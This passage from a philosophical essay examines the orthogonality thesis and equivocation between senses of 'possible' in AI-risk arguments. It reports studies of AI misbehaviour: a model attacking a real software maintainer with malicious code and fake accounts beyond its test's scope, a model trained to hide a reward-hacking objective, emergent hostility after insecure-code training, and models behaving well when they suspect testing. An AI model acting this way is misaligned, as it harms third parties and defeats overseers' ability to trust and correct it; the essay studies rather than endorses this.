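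*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that for many properties of programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program with the property will still have it after its next self-modification. This rules out a general test, but some particular self-modifying agent might still provably keep its goal of making paperclips. Similarly, Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet we can see that a program that prints one word and stops will stop. If the theorem did count against stable goals, it would count against stable kindness as much as stable paperclip making.

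## Do the laws of nature allow such agents?

AIXI and its relatives can pursue almost any goal, but the versions that might count as superintelligent need far more computing power than our universe contains. To establish the nomological reading, a defender needs highly intelligent agents that could exist here. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to get from agents like AIXI to physically possible ones.

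### A designer with unlimited resources

Armstrong imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with impractical resources and some goal G. It must design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. The super-agent is so intelligent that it would find the most effective design. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible in practice, because if it could succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it designs can exist in our world.

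That is true, but it doesn't establish the "if" clause. Let D be the set of designs that our physics allows, and let e(d) be how well design d would achieve G. The super-agent picks the design with the highest e(d). If D is finite, as Lloyd's limits suggest for anything inside the observable universe, then it has a best design, but that design may not be good. Suppose the best possible machine for curing diseases would score 100, while some unknown law prevents any paperclip maker from scoring above 30. The super-agent would search every design and return a paperclip maker that scores no more than 30. Likewise, if we asked it for the fastest possible spaceship, it would give us one slower than light.

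The super-agent considers every design, so it succeeds if and only if a highly effective one exists. Assuming that it would succeed therefore means assuming the conclusion.

The thought experiment is still useful because it removes some ordinary reasons to expect failure. Human engineers might fail to build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer because they lacked the right training method or the machine's goal drifted as it learned. The super-agent can try every method and work out in advance how each design would develop, so it can discard any that would lose interest in paperclips. If even the super-agent fails, then every design that physics allows must either plan badly or stop pursuing paperclips. The denier therefore needs to say what feature of our physics could have that effect, though the argument doesn't prove that there is none.

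The super-agent also selects for results, not motives. The most effective paperclip maker might want something else and make paperclips to get it. Armstrong would probably still say that it has the goal of making paperclips, since his rough test for having a goal depends only on outcomes. Anyone who cares about *final* goals has to give the super-agent stricter instructions, such as to consider only machines that would keep making paperclips even if they gained nothing else by it.

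### What a denier must accept

Armstrong next lists what someone has to believe in order to deny the thesis for a goal G:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with huge resources and a million years.
4. A human society with ample resources and a strong motivation to achieve G could not achieve it. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
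5. The same goes for any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce such an agent.

He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims" and says that the later ones all derive from the first.

If energy is conserved, no being, however intelligent, could design a machine that gives out more energy than it takes in. No society could build one in a million years, and no animal could evolve to work that way. Physicists accept these consequences because they have excellent evidence for the law. A long list of consequences shows how much a law excludes, and so how good the evidence for it should be, but it doesn't make the law less likely. People who deny orthogonality have no comparably well-tested law to point to, so the list of consequences of their view does put them at a disadvantage.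 If they found such a law, the list would no longer count against them.

Armstrong thinks claim 4 runs counter to everything we know about human nature. It would be the most damaging item on the list, but it doesn't follow from claim 1. In a footnote, he suggests that a society might be motivated simply by a powerful being's threat to destroy everyone if they fail. People under such a threat would pursue G to stay alive, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns what agents want for its own sake. Someone who denies the thesis can therefore accept that a threatened society could pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

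Armstrong narrows this gap with a thought experiment. Someone held at gunpoint may carry out the gunman's wishes in minute detail without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes a machine that combines both roles. A human-level AI values its own survival above everything else, and a simple program measures progress toward G and punishes or erases the AI if there is too little. Seen from outside, the whole machine pursues G. People affected by it would have no reason to care that the AI inside only wants to survive, but this might matter philosophically if the claim is that no intelligent mind could want G for itself.

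### Joining an oracle to a modest agent

Armstrong uses "oracle" for a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of human intelligence that has goal G. This AI thinks of several actions, asks the oracle about the results of each, and takes the action that best achieves G. Together they form a superintelligent AI with goal G. Armstrong concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is wrong, nobody can build an oracle.

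The modest AI might never think of the best actions, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible plans a million bits long and it can't ask about them all. But it can leave the search to the oracle. It could ask, "Suppose you spent a day searching for the plan that would produce the most paperclips. Is the first bit of the best plan you would find a 1?" It then asks about the second bit, and so on. After a million yes-or-no answers it has the whole plan, having asked only factual questions.

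Someone who thinks that every superintelligence is moral will reply that the oracle would see what the questions were for, and would lie or refuse to answer. Armstrong's oracle answers accurately by definition, so this reply implies that no such oracle could exist. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, but his opponent can accept it, because an oracle that cares only about accuracy, even when its answers will get everyone killed, would itself be a superintelligence without moral goals. Against this opponent, then, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

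The argument is stronger if the oracle has no goals and just outputs predictions, as a weather model outputs temperatures. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to choose between them. A denier who believes in moral superintelligences therefore already accepts that some part of them makes excellent predictions. The denier has to explain why nobody could use that part for another purpose, or why it would stop working if they did. One possible explanation is that good prediction requires constant decisions about what deserves attention, and that those decisions depend on the agent's values.

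Armstrong describes some further tricks. A superintelligence that loves humanity might agree to pursue G for one day in return for a sufficiently wonderful reward. Its owners turn it off that evening, start a fresh copy the next morning and make the same offer. No copy ever collects its reward, and the paperclips pile up. To say that this must fail, a denier has to hold that a program can perform certain actions if it will keep running afterwards, but that no program can perform the same actions if it won't. (A superintelligence might of course see through the offer.)

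In another arrangement, a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G checks everything a superintelligence does. Armstrong concedes that this one fails if the superintelligence can trick or seduce any group of human-level beings.

### Being paid to make paperclips

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people to make paperclips. He argues that if someone who wants the money can manage the planning, an agent that just wants paperclips should be able to as well. He concludes that such an agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be if the aliens were paying.

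The argument concerns what a superintelligence could work out, not what it would agree to do, so it doesn't matter that a moral superintelligence might refuse to plan how to make paperclips if the plan involved killing people. A pacifist historian can still explain how a general should have attacked. Anyone who accepts that some superintelligence is physically possible should therefore accept that superintelligent planning for paperclips is possible too.

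It is less obvious that the planning would go equally well under a different motive. People who take the aliens' money still have their other values. They are curious and get bored with methods that don't work, and these traits may make them better planners. Yudkowsky responds to the point about curiosity. Anyone who objects that a paperclip maximizer would neglect electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the machine does, but a sufficiently intelligent machine would know it too, and would study electromagnetism for the sake of paperclips. Curiosity also leads to useful discoveries that nobody foresees, but the history of science is full of these, so the machine could have good reason to do some research with no obvious connection to paperclips.

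Yudkowsky says he would be wrong if an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only by failing to realize how pointless they are. Such an agent would need a defect in its understanding of itself, which would limit its intelligence. A superintelligence working for pay would not need this defect and could be far more capable. The example of the aliens cannot rule this out, because it covers only how to make paperclips, not how to keep wanting them. To argue that an agent could keep wanting them, Yudkowsky relies on the Gandhi argument and the research on tiling agents. The best designs from that research were still far too slow to run.

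### Christiano on efficiency

Christiano thinks the only robust argument for orthogonality is that it probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, and he calls even that "a bit dicey". This argument implies nothing about how efficiently an agent with limited computing power could pursue a given goal. In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, he suggests several ways efficiency might depend on the goal.

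One involves competition inside the agent. A powerful agent may contain many varied processes, some of which may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal, as cancer cells do. Suppressing them might take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to reproduce and expand its influence could put less effort into this, because it would not mind what it turned into. Agents with more specific goals, whether paperclips or human happiness, would then be at a disadvantage.

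Christiano also suspects that some useful algorithms may be built around optimizing what reaches an agent's senses, such as a reward signal. Redirecting these algorithms toward anything in the outside world might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources.

His remaining suggestion concerns mid-level behavior, between the agent's overall plan and its smallest operations. Taken literally, orthogonality seems to require that an agent can run arbitrarily large internal computations that are mostly independent of its goal. But at some level of organization, an agent's behavior may have to reflect what it is trying to achieve. Christiano imagines a system that devotes only 0.0000001 percent of its storage, or one part in a billion, to its goal. If the goal takes a million bits to describe, there is room for one copy in every

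10⁶ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁵

bits of storage. Smaller parts of the system have to work without a full description of the goal. A goal of a thousand bits could guide parts a thousand times smaller. An agent can shorten a complicated goal by pointing to it, as in "I want whatever is written in that envelope". But if the pointer is longer than the simplest goals, agents with simple goals keep some advantage.

This last problem would be worse for human values than for paperclips, and Christiano says he mostly imagines orthogonality failing for human values. He adds that most plausible failures would be bad news, so his objections give little support to the hope that intelligence will bring morality. They fit better with what Armstrong calls *incompleteness*, the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have. Armstrong admits that his arguments work less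 well against incompleteness than against the claim that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals.

Yudkowsky would settle for 95 percent efficiency, but Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which efficiency approaches 100 percent as agents become more sophisticated. He illustrates how much the missing 5 percent might matter with a toy model of two projects racing to take over the world, in which the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two in either direction, so a project with a 5 percent handicap wins about 48 percent of the time instead of 50.

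The calculation uses logarithms. The handicap is ln 0.95, or about −0.05. The difference between two such projects has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98. The handicap is therefore about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and for a normal distribution

Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.48

where Φ gives the probability of falling below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. By the same formula, a project that was half as efficient would win about 24 percent of the time, and one that was a tenth as efficient would win about 1 percent. Christiano calls the 5 percent loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". He is more worried that people will convince themselves that some approach to AI is 10 percent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 percent as effective. That is one reason he prefers the stricter standard.

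The nomological reading doesn't require any particular level of efficiency, and a paperclip maximizer half as efficient as its rivals might match them by using twice as much computing power. It would fall short only near the physical limit on computing power, where it couldn't get twice as much. A more serious obstacle would be a loss of efficiency that grew with the agent's size until extra computing power no longer helped. Unruly inner processes might cause such a loss, since a larger agent has room for more of them. But a whale has around a thousand times as many cells as a human and is not a thousand times as likely to get cancer, so the effort needed to control such processes need not grow in proportion to size. For the nomological reading, whether the loss keeps growing matters more than whether it is 5 percent or 50 percent.

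### Values that evolved

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden because living things have to keep themselves alive. Natural selection has given them mechanisms that reject dangerous actions before these can kill them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Vision and learning evolved to help animals survive by looking further ahead, so they pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore everything else.

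That may be right about organisms, but the nomological reading requires only that some physically possible route to intelligence leads to a paperclip maximizer. Every eye in nature belongs to an organism that needs food, but cameras form images without it. The paper itself credits large language models with "remarkable intelligence" but says that they take their goals from their users and have no drive to maintain themselves. By its own account, intelligence can exist without the drives that evolution gave to animals.

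The paper also offers an argument that would amount to a law of nature if it worked. Suppose an agent kept its values separate from its knowledge and chose by calculating which course of action scored highest. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and the paper assumes a game of about 60 turns. That gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences to evaluate. For a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰. No computer in our universe could examine them all. The paper concludes that real agents cope only because their values tell them what is relevant, and that a machine with one rigid goal would lack this filter.

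The arithmetic rules out exhaustive search, but a highly intelligent agent doesn't need it. Chess programs have a single fixed aim and beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They estimate how promising each position is and spend little time on those that look bad. A program can learn to make these estimates from the results of its own games, so it needs no value besides winning to decide which positions to examine. A paperclip maximizer could learn in the same way to pay more attention to steel mills than to sunsets.

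The real world is more open-ended than chess. The paper lists things that might obstruct a paperclip maximizer, including hurricanes, nesting birds and quantum fluctuations, and says that no agent could eliminate every possible obstacle. That is true, but people run factories without eliminating every possible obstacle.

The paper's better point is that competing values keep animals flexible. When a twig cracks, fear can take over from hunger. But a paperclip maximizer would also have reason to react to the twig, since it can't make paperclips if something destroys it. An agent can change its means while keeping the same end. If a mixture of values gives some benefit that no single-minded agent could reproduce, single-mindedness has a disadvantage of the kind Christiano describes. To turn this into a law, someone would have to show that the disadvantage makes intelligent single-minded agents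 impossible.

The paper says the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. It predicts that a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose using people as raw material. Experiments on trained models can test whether values come with knowledge in this way.

### What trained systems show

If an agent in our world has a certain goal and a certain level of intelligence, the laws of nature allow that combination, and we can know this without a theory that explains how. Armstrong begins with brilliant scientists, from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological weapons research in the Second World War. He adds that if anyone has ever had a goal, however bizarre, we could build an AI with the same goal, for instance by digitally copying that person's mind (assuming that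 we can build human-level AI at all). This argument covers many goals, but only at human levels of intelligence.

Researchers can change a language model's training and see what happens to its apparent values. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues further trained several models on 6,000 examples of an AI assistant writing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. On a selected set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did.

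A few thousand pieces of bad code can't have taught GPT-4o much about the world, so its apparent values seem to have changed a great deal while its knowledge changed very little. This counts against the view that values come automatically with knowledge. But a model that is hostile in a fifth of its answers is not clearly pursuing any final goal.

In another experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One document claim, for example, was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores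 from reward models, not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim, then challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. This model is closer to a capable system with an odd goal chosen by its makers, though it is hard to say whether it wanted high scores for their own sake.

Some evidence points the other way. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had many language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then calculated how much each model valued each outcome. The values of larger, more capable models were more coherent and more similar to each other. If greater intelligence always had this effect, the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt. But these models had learned from much the same text, and their developers had used similar methods, so the similarity may again come from one way of building AI rather than from intelligence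 itself. The models were also not obviously converging on morality, since some valued human lives more in some countries than in others.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites other studies in which models that reason better in general also reason better about moral problems. This is evidence of what Myers and Everett call moral competence, but it doesn't show whether a model acts on its moral reasoning.

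### Attacks that a model had called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

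During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this mistake explained what it did. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from that point for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

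With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

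Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

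The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models, but fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's later models. We would expect roughly this pattern if conduct depended on the details of training and not on intelligence alone. However, Anthropic's later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause.

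Mythos 5 may not be a real amoralist, because knowing that an action is wrong when asked is different from having that in mind when acting. Among the runs in which models attacked, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11 to 57 percent, depending on the model, and that reasoning often came with a claim that the targets were simulated. An internalist could therefore say that Mythos 5 made no sincere moral judgment while it was attacking. The experiments do show that a system able to give the right moral answer may not act on it.

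It is also unclear whether a final goal was involved. The attack was a means of getting the protected data, which the testers had told the model to get. Järviniemi and colleagues think the underlying motive was probably to complete assigned tasks, although they say this is difficult to analyze. By Armstrong's rough test, the model's persistence under so many different edits is a sign that it had a goal. But the test doesn't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from a job someone has given it, and Mythos 5 would presumably have stopped trying to get the data if its instructions had changed.

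### From present systems to superintelligence

Suppose researchers built a system that clearly wanted only paperclips and had intelligence n₀. Since the thesis requires intelligence of *at least* n, this one system would prove it for paperclips at every level up to n₀, but not at higher levels. Someone who denies the thesis could say that goals can no longer vary freely beyond some threshold above n₀. For example, perhaps no agent can get past a certain level without becoming good at philosophy, and perhaps any agent that is good at philosophy comes to see a goal like paperclips as arbitrary and gives it up.

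No experiment on existing systems can refute this, because none of them would have reached the threshold. But each time researchers build a more capable system and can still train it toward different goals, the denier has to raise the threshold and needs a reason to expect it just beyond the latest model.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong adds that an AI with goal G would have as much reason to avoid such a threshold as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. The threshold would have to work even on agents that knew about it and were trying to keep their goals. He also asks why agents that failed to keep their goals should all end up with the same new one, when accidents and faulty designs could just as easily give them many different ones. An agent also might not need to cross the threshold. In a footnote, Armstrong suggests linking many AIs, each below the threshold, into a "superorganism"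 that could be highly intelligent as a whole and have any goal its builders chose.

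## Arguments that switch between the readings

Arguments about AI danger usually start from what could exist and end with what people should worry about. If "could" changes meaning partway through, the argument fails, even if each sentence is true under some reading of the word. Müller and Cannon criticize a similar shift in the meaning of "intelligence". Both defenders and critics of orthogonality make this mistake with "possible".

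### One argument with three conclusions

The forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* introduces Müller and Cannon's paper. It restates their version of the standard argument and concludes that superintelligence is possible and "might have a goal" at odds with human existence. The words "possible" and "might" do not specify which kind of possibility the argument establishes.

To separate the kinds, let A be this description:

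*People share a world with a superintelligence that they cannot control, that wants only paperclips, and that would get more paperclips by killing them all.*

Let D be "a superintelligence kills everyone". A machine that fits the description would see that killing people leads to more paperclips, and nobody could stop it, so D follows from A more or less by definition. (The orthogonality thesis alone does not show that A is possible, since a world with a paperclip maximizer in it may contain no people. Assume for the sake of argument that adding people causes no new problem.)

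On the coherence reading, the argument is:

1. No contradiction follows from A.
2. It is contradictory to suppose A without D.
3. So no contradiction follows from D.

The coherence of an unsafe superintelligence refutes the claim that the meaning of "superintelligence" guarantees safety, but it gives no reason to fear such a machine. An invasion by faster-than-light spaceships is equally coherent, but we have no reason to prepare for one because it is physically impossible.

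On the metaphysical reading, it becomes:

1. A is true in some possible world.
2. D is true in every possible world in which A is true.
3. So D is true in some possible world.

A possible world with an intelligent agent that lacks goodwill refutes the belief that intelligence by its very nature brings goodwill under any laws of physics. But that world might have different laws and far more matter than ours, so people in our world may have nothing to worry about.

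On the nomological reading, it becomes:

1. A is true in some world with our laws of nature.
2. D is true in every world with our laws in which A is true.
3. So our laws of nature allow a superintelligence to kill everyone.

This conclusion matters more to us because it means that the laws of physics do not rule out the danger. However, those laws also allow all the air in a room to gather in the left half and suffocate anyone on the right. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, for just 100 molecules. It is far smaller for a whole room, which contains about 10²⁷ molecules.

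Each version is valid as long as "possible" keeps one meaning. The argument fails when it takes its premises from one version and its conclusion from another. For example, a ship that flies at twice the speed of light is coherent, and any such ship would reach Neptune in about two hours. It doesn't follow that anyone could reach Neptune in two hours under our physics. Someone who cites AIXI as proof that a dangerous machine could exist in our universe makes the same mistake.

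None of the three conclusions yields a probability, though the nomological one can change a probability that someone already has. Let t be a person's probability that some law of nature rules out every dangerous superintelligence, and let r be the probability of disaster if there is no such law. The person's overall probability of disaster is

(1 − t) × r

A proof that our laws allow such a machine reduces t to zero but leaves r unchanged, because r depends on what people build and how carefully they build it. Someone who had put t at 50 percent and r at 4 percent would raise their overall estimate from 2 percent to 4 percent, while someone who had put t at 1 percent would barely change theirs.

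### The charge in "2.5 orthogonality theses"

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a motte-and-bailey argument. The name comes from a type of medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and a fortified mound, the motte, to which the defenders could retreat. Someone who argues in this way makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the ambitious one when the attack is over. Sasha, the post's author, distinguishes three claims:

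- **The motte:** in theory, almost any motivation can go with high intelligence, so AI will not *necessarily* be friendly.
- **The inner bailey:** there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- **The outer bailey:** intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so a friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

The outer bailey's pessimism rests on the number of possible goals. If only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, and intelligence doesn't make those goals more likely, then a superintelligence picked at random will almost certainly have one of the others.

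Sasha doesn't think Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone, but blames some of their wording. Many people understand "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, which suggests the outer bailey. Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals could suggest that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who reads Armstrong this way doesn't know what "constraint" means. He is right about the word, since a die can be biased to land on six 99 times out of 100 without being prevented from landing on two. Sasha answered that a misreading still matters if it affects people's decisions.

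Sasha also finds an ambiguity within the motte. It could mean that we *know* of no proof or physical law that forces intelligence and motivation together, or that there *is* no such law. The first claim needs no argument, so Sasha takes Bostrom and Armstrong to be supporting the second. But someone who guessed the exact law of gravitation long before its discovery would have seemed to be claiming something wildly improbable, and a law connecting intelligence with motivation might seem just as improbable now. This is a fair warning against ruling out such a law just because nobody can think of a likely one, though it isn't evidence that one exists.

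Sasha ran two small polls to find out how people understand the thesis. One asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship". But someone pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom claims. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. However, an early commenter had called the idea of no statistical relationship clearly false, which may have discouraged others from choosing it.

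In one poll, 88 percent of respondents seemed to accept the strong interpretation, but at most 23 percent did in the other. Sasha estimates that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis interpret it this way, and the polls can hardly support a narrower range. Byrnes also objected that neither poll mentioned that programmers will be trying to build friendly machines. He accepts something like the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated across all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks human programmers are much less likely to produce an AI with a randomly selected goal. Someone who gave the strong answer in the poll might agree with him.

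Published examples are better evidence of the confusion. Sasha cites a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on food supplies after global catastrophes. The paper calls a superintelligence's goals "essentially arbitrary" and refers to Bostrom's article. Bostrom's thesis implies that the goals *could* be almost anything, but it leaves open whether the way people build the machine will make some goals more likely than others. Byrnes told Sasha that he couldn't recall anyone treating orthogonality as *the* reason to work on AI safety, and that popular writers on AI risk all use other arguments. But one reader of the post admitted that, until then, they had thought orthogonality was the main reason for researchers' concern.

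### Cars, and goals picked at random

Another commenter on Sasha's post compares AI with cars, an example borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. People could in principle give cars any goal, but this has almost no bearing on which goals cars will actually have. For example, a car with the goal of hitting pedestrians is physically possible, but no manufacturer wants to sell one.

The comparison shows that possibility is not enough to make danger likely. It doesn't show that AI is as safe as cars in this respect, because engineers understand steering much better than they understand how training shapes a model's goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, says that a superintelligence could "in principle" pursue any final goal, and that "in practice", superintelligences built with current methods can end up with a wide variety of goals that researchers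 find hard to predict or shape. The experiment in which training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile gives the second claim some support, since the training examples were not about hostility. If that claim is true, the comparison with cars fails, but the claim needs evidence of this kind and does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

Without such evidence, one might try to get a probability the way a commenter on the post proposes, by estimating the size of the space of possible goals, supposing that an AI starts at a random point in it, and then adjusting for everything else we know. But "random" has no single meaning here, and different ways of describing goals can make friendly ones more or less common. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Half the cubes have sides of at most six inches if every length is equally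 likely, but only an eighth do if every volume is equally likely, since (1/2)³ = 1/8. Byrnes also says that human programmers do not pick at random from the 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs.

### Yudkowsky's letter to Caplan

The commenter who mentioned cars was criticizing a letter that Yudkowsky (2016) wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had listed unfriendly AI among several disasters he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky asked which of these statements Caplan denied:

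1. The orthogonality thesis is true, AIs are not automatically nice, and moral internalism is false.
2. Agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and control (instrumental convergence).
3. AIs may become far more capable, perhaps very rapidly.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem, because AI "by default does things we regard as harmful" and can become very powerful.

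The commenter objected that this argument shows only that AI will not *necessarily* be friendly. The orthogonality thesis by itself does show only that. Instrumental convergence strengthens the argument, because if most goals give an agent a reason to take what people need, then most mistakes in choosing its goal will be dangerous. But how often developers will make such mistakes is a separate question, and anyone who says "by default" is assuming an answer to it.

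Yudkowsky does go on to argue for an answer, in a part of the letter that the commenter hadn't seen until someone pointed it out. He compares building a safe superintelligence to launching a rocket, because methods that work under ordinary stress may fail under extreme stress. He also compares it to sending a probe to Neptune, because engineers can test the probe only on Earth, where conditions are different, and can repair its software remotely only if the antenna still works. Above all, he compares it to cryptography, because once something goes wrong, a powerful intelligence may be searching for flaws in the safety measures. He thought that the people building AI in 2016 had little immediate incentive to work on these problems.

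These analogies may be poor, but they are about difficulty, which is the right subject for an argument about likelihood. Yudkowsky also lists ways he could be wrong. For example, he might be mistaken about moral internalism, or the problem might be far easier than it looks. He adds that it "wouldn't be extremely surprising" if the future went well, though he would have to learn something new.

Caplan (2016) answered that he agreed AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge, but wrongly assumed that its parts were all roughly synonymous. The orthogonality thesis is about nearly every goal, whereas one possible AI that isn't nice is enough to show that AIs are not automatically nice. The thesis also conflicts with only the universalist form of moral internalism. Still, Caplan's answer shows that he and Yudkowsky agreed that an unfriendly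 superintelligence is possible and disagreed about how likely one is.

Bostrom, too, mostly keeps the claims apart. In the footnote in his 2012 paper, he says the thesis does not imply practical ease, and in his 2014 book he adds a premise about ease before drawing a practical conclusion. There he describes a machine that cares only about the digits of pi as "no less possible" than one with humane values, and "technically a lot easier" to build. He infers that, without special effort, the first superintelligence *may* have some such goal. The premise about ease concerns building machines, not what is possible in theory, and it could be false, particularly if developers continue to train AI on human writing.

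### What one counterexample can refute

Defenders reply to the charge of equivocation that the thesis is meant to rebut the belief that intelligence automatically makes an AI good, not to show that AI will probably be dangerous. According to Müller and Cannon, the argument for existential risk requires the premise that a superintelligence is "not necessarily ethical", and a single possible counterexample is enough to establish that.

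The counterexample must be possible in the same sense in which the opponent's claim is necessary. If M is "every superintelligence is moral", then

¬□M = ◇¬M

holds only if □ and ◇ are of the same kind. An immoral superintelligence that is merely coherent refutes the claim that superintelligence is moral by definition. It does not refute the claim that our laws of nature make every superintelligence moral, which requires a counterexample that could exist under those laws. AIXItl is therefore a good answer to someone who relies on the meaning of "intelligence" and a bad answer to someone who relies on physics.

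One commenter on Sasha's post doubts that anyone holds the view it argues against, because it would be crazy to think that an unfriendly AI is logically impossible. But a realist who thinks that moral truths necessarily motivate every superintelligence has to say that an immoral one is impossible, at least metaphysically. Most people who expect intelligent machines to be kind, though, probably think only that kindness is *likely*, and showing that an unkind machine is possible doesn't refute them. A defender of the thesis who answers "it will probably be nice" with "it need not be nice" is making the same switch as before.

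Another commenter thinks that even this weak reply is enough to justify worry, because many different people will start many AIs. Things might go well a thousand times and then go wrong with "the 1042nd AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Suppose that each AI independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one of 1,042 does so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁴²

If p is one in a thousand, this is about 65 percent. If p is one in a million, it is about 0.1 percent. The number of attempts matters a great deal, but only in combination with a value for p. If we know only that a catastrophe is possible, we can't conclude anything about p except that we shouldn't assume it is exactly zero.

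### True but useless, or useful but implausible

Geraschenko thinks people can interpret the thesis as "true-but-useless" when they defend it and as "useful-but-implausible" when they want to draw conclusions from it, and may not notice that they have switched.

The modest interpretation has some use in refuting inevitability. Geraschenko agrees that strong inevitability is unreasonable, but points out that it isn't the only alternative to orthogonality. For example, the powerful agents that people could build might have a limited range of goals without all sharing the same one. Arguments about agents with unlimited computing power don't count against this view because, as he says, they concern a broader space of minds than the one we care about.

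Yudkowsky also makes a more specific claim, which he calls *implementation dependence* and which largely avoids the dilemma. He claims that the methods people could use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. He describes this as the core of the policy argument that people must and can solve the problem of giving AI the right values. The claim is useful because it concerns machines that people could build, and it is plausible because small changes in training already produce large changes in how language models behave. But it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis. Almost every feasible method might lead to the same goal even though other goals are possible in theory, a situation Yudkowsky calls *pragmatic inevitability*. If that goal were a good one, people would be safe and the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

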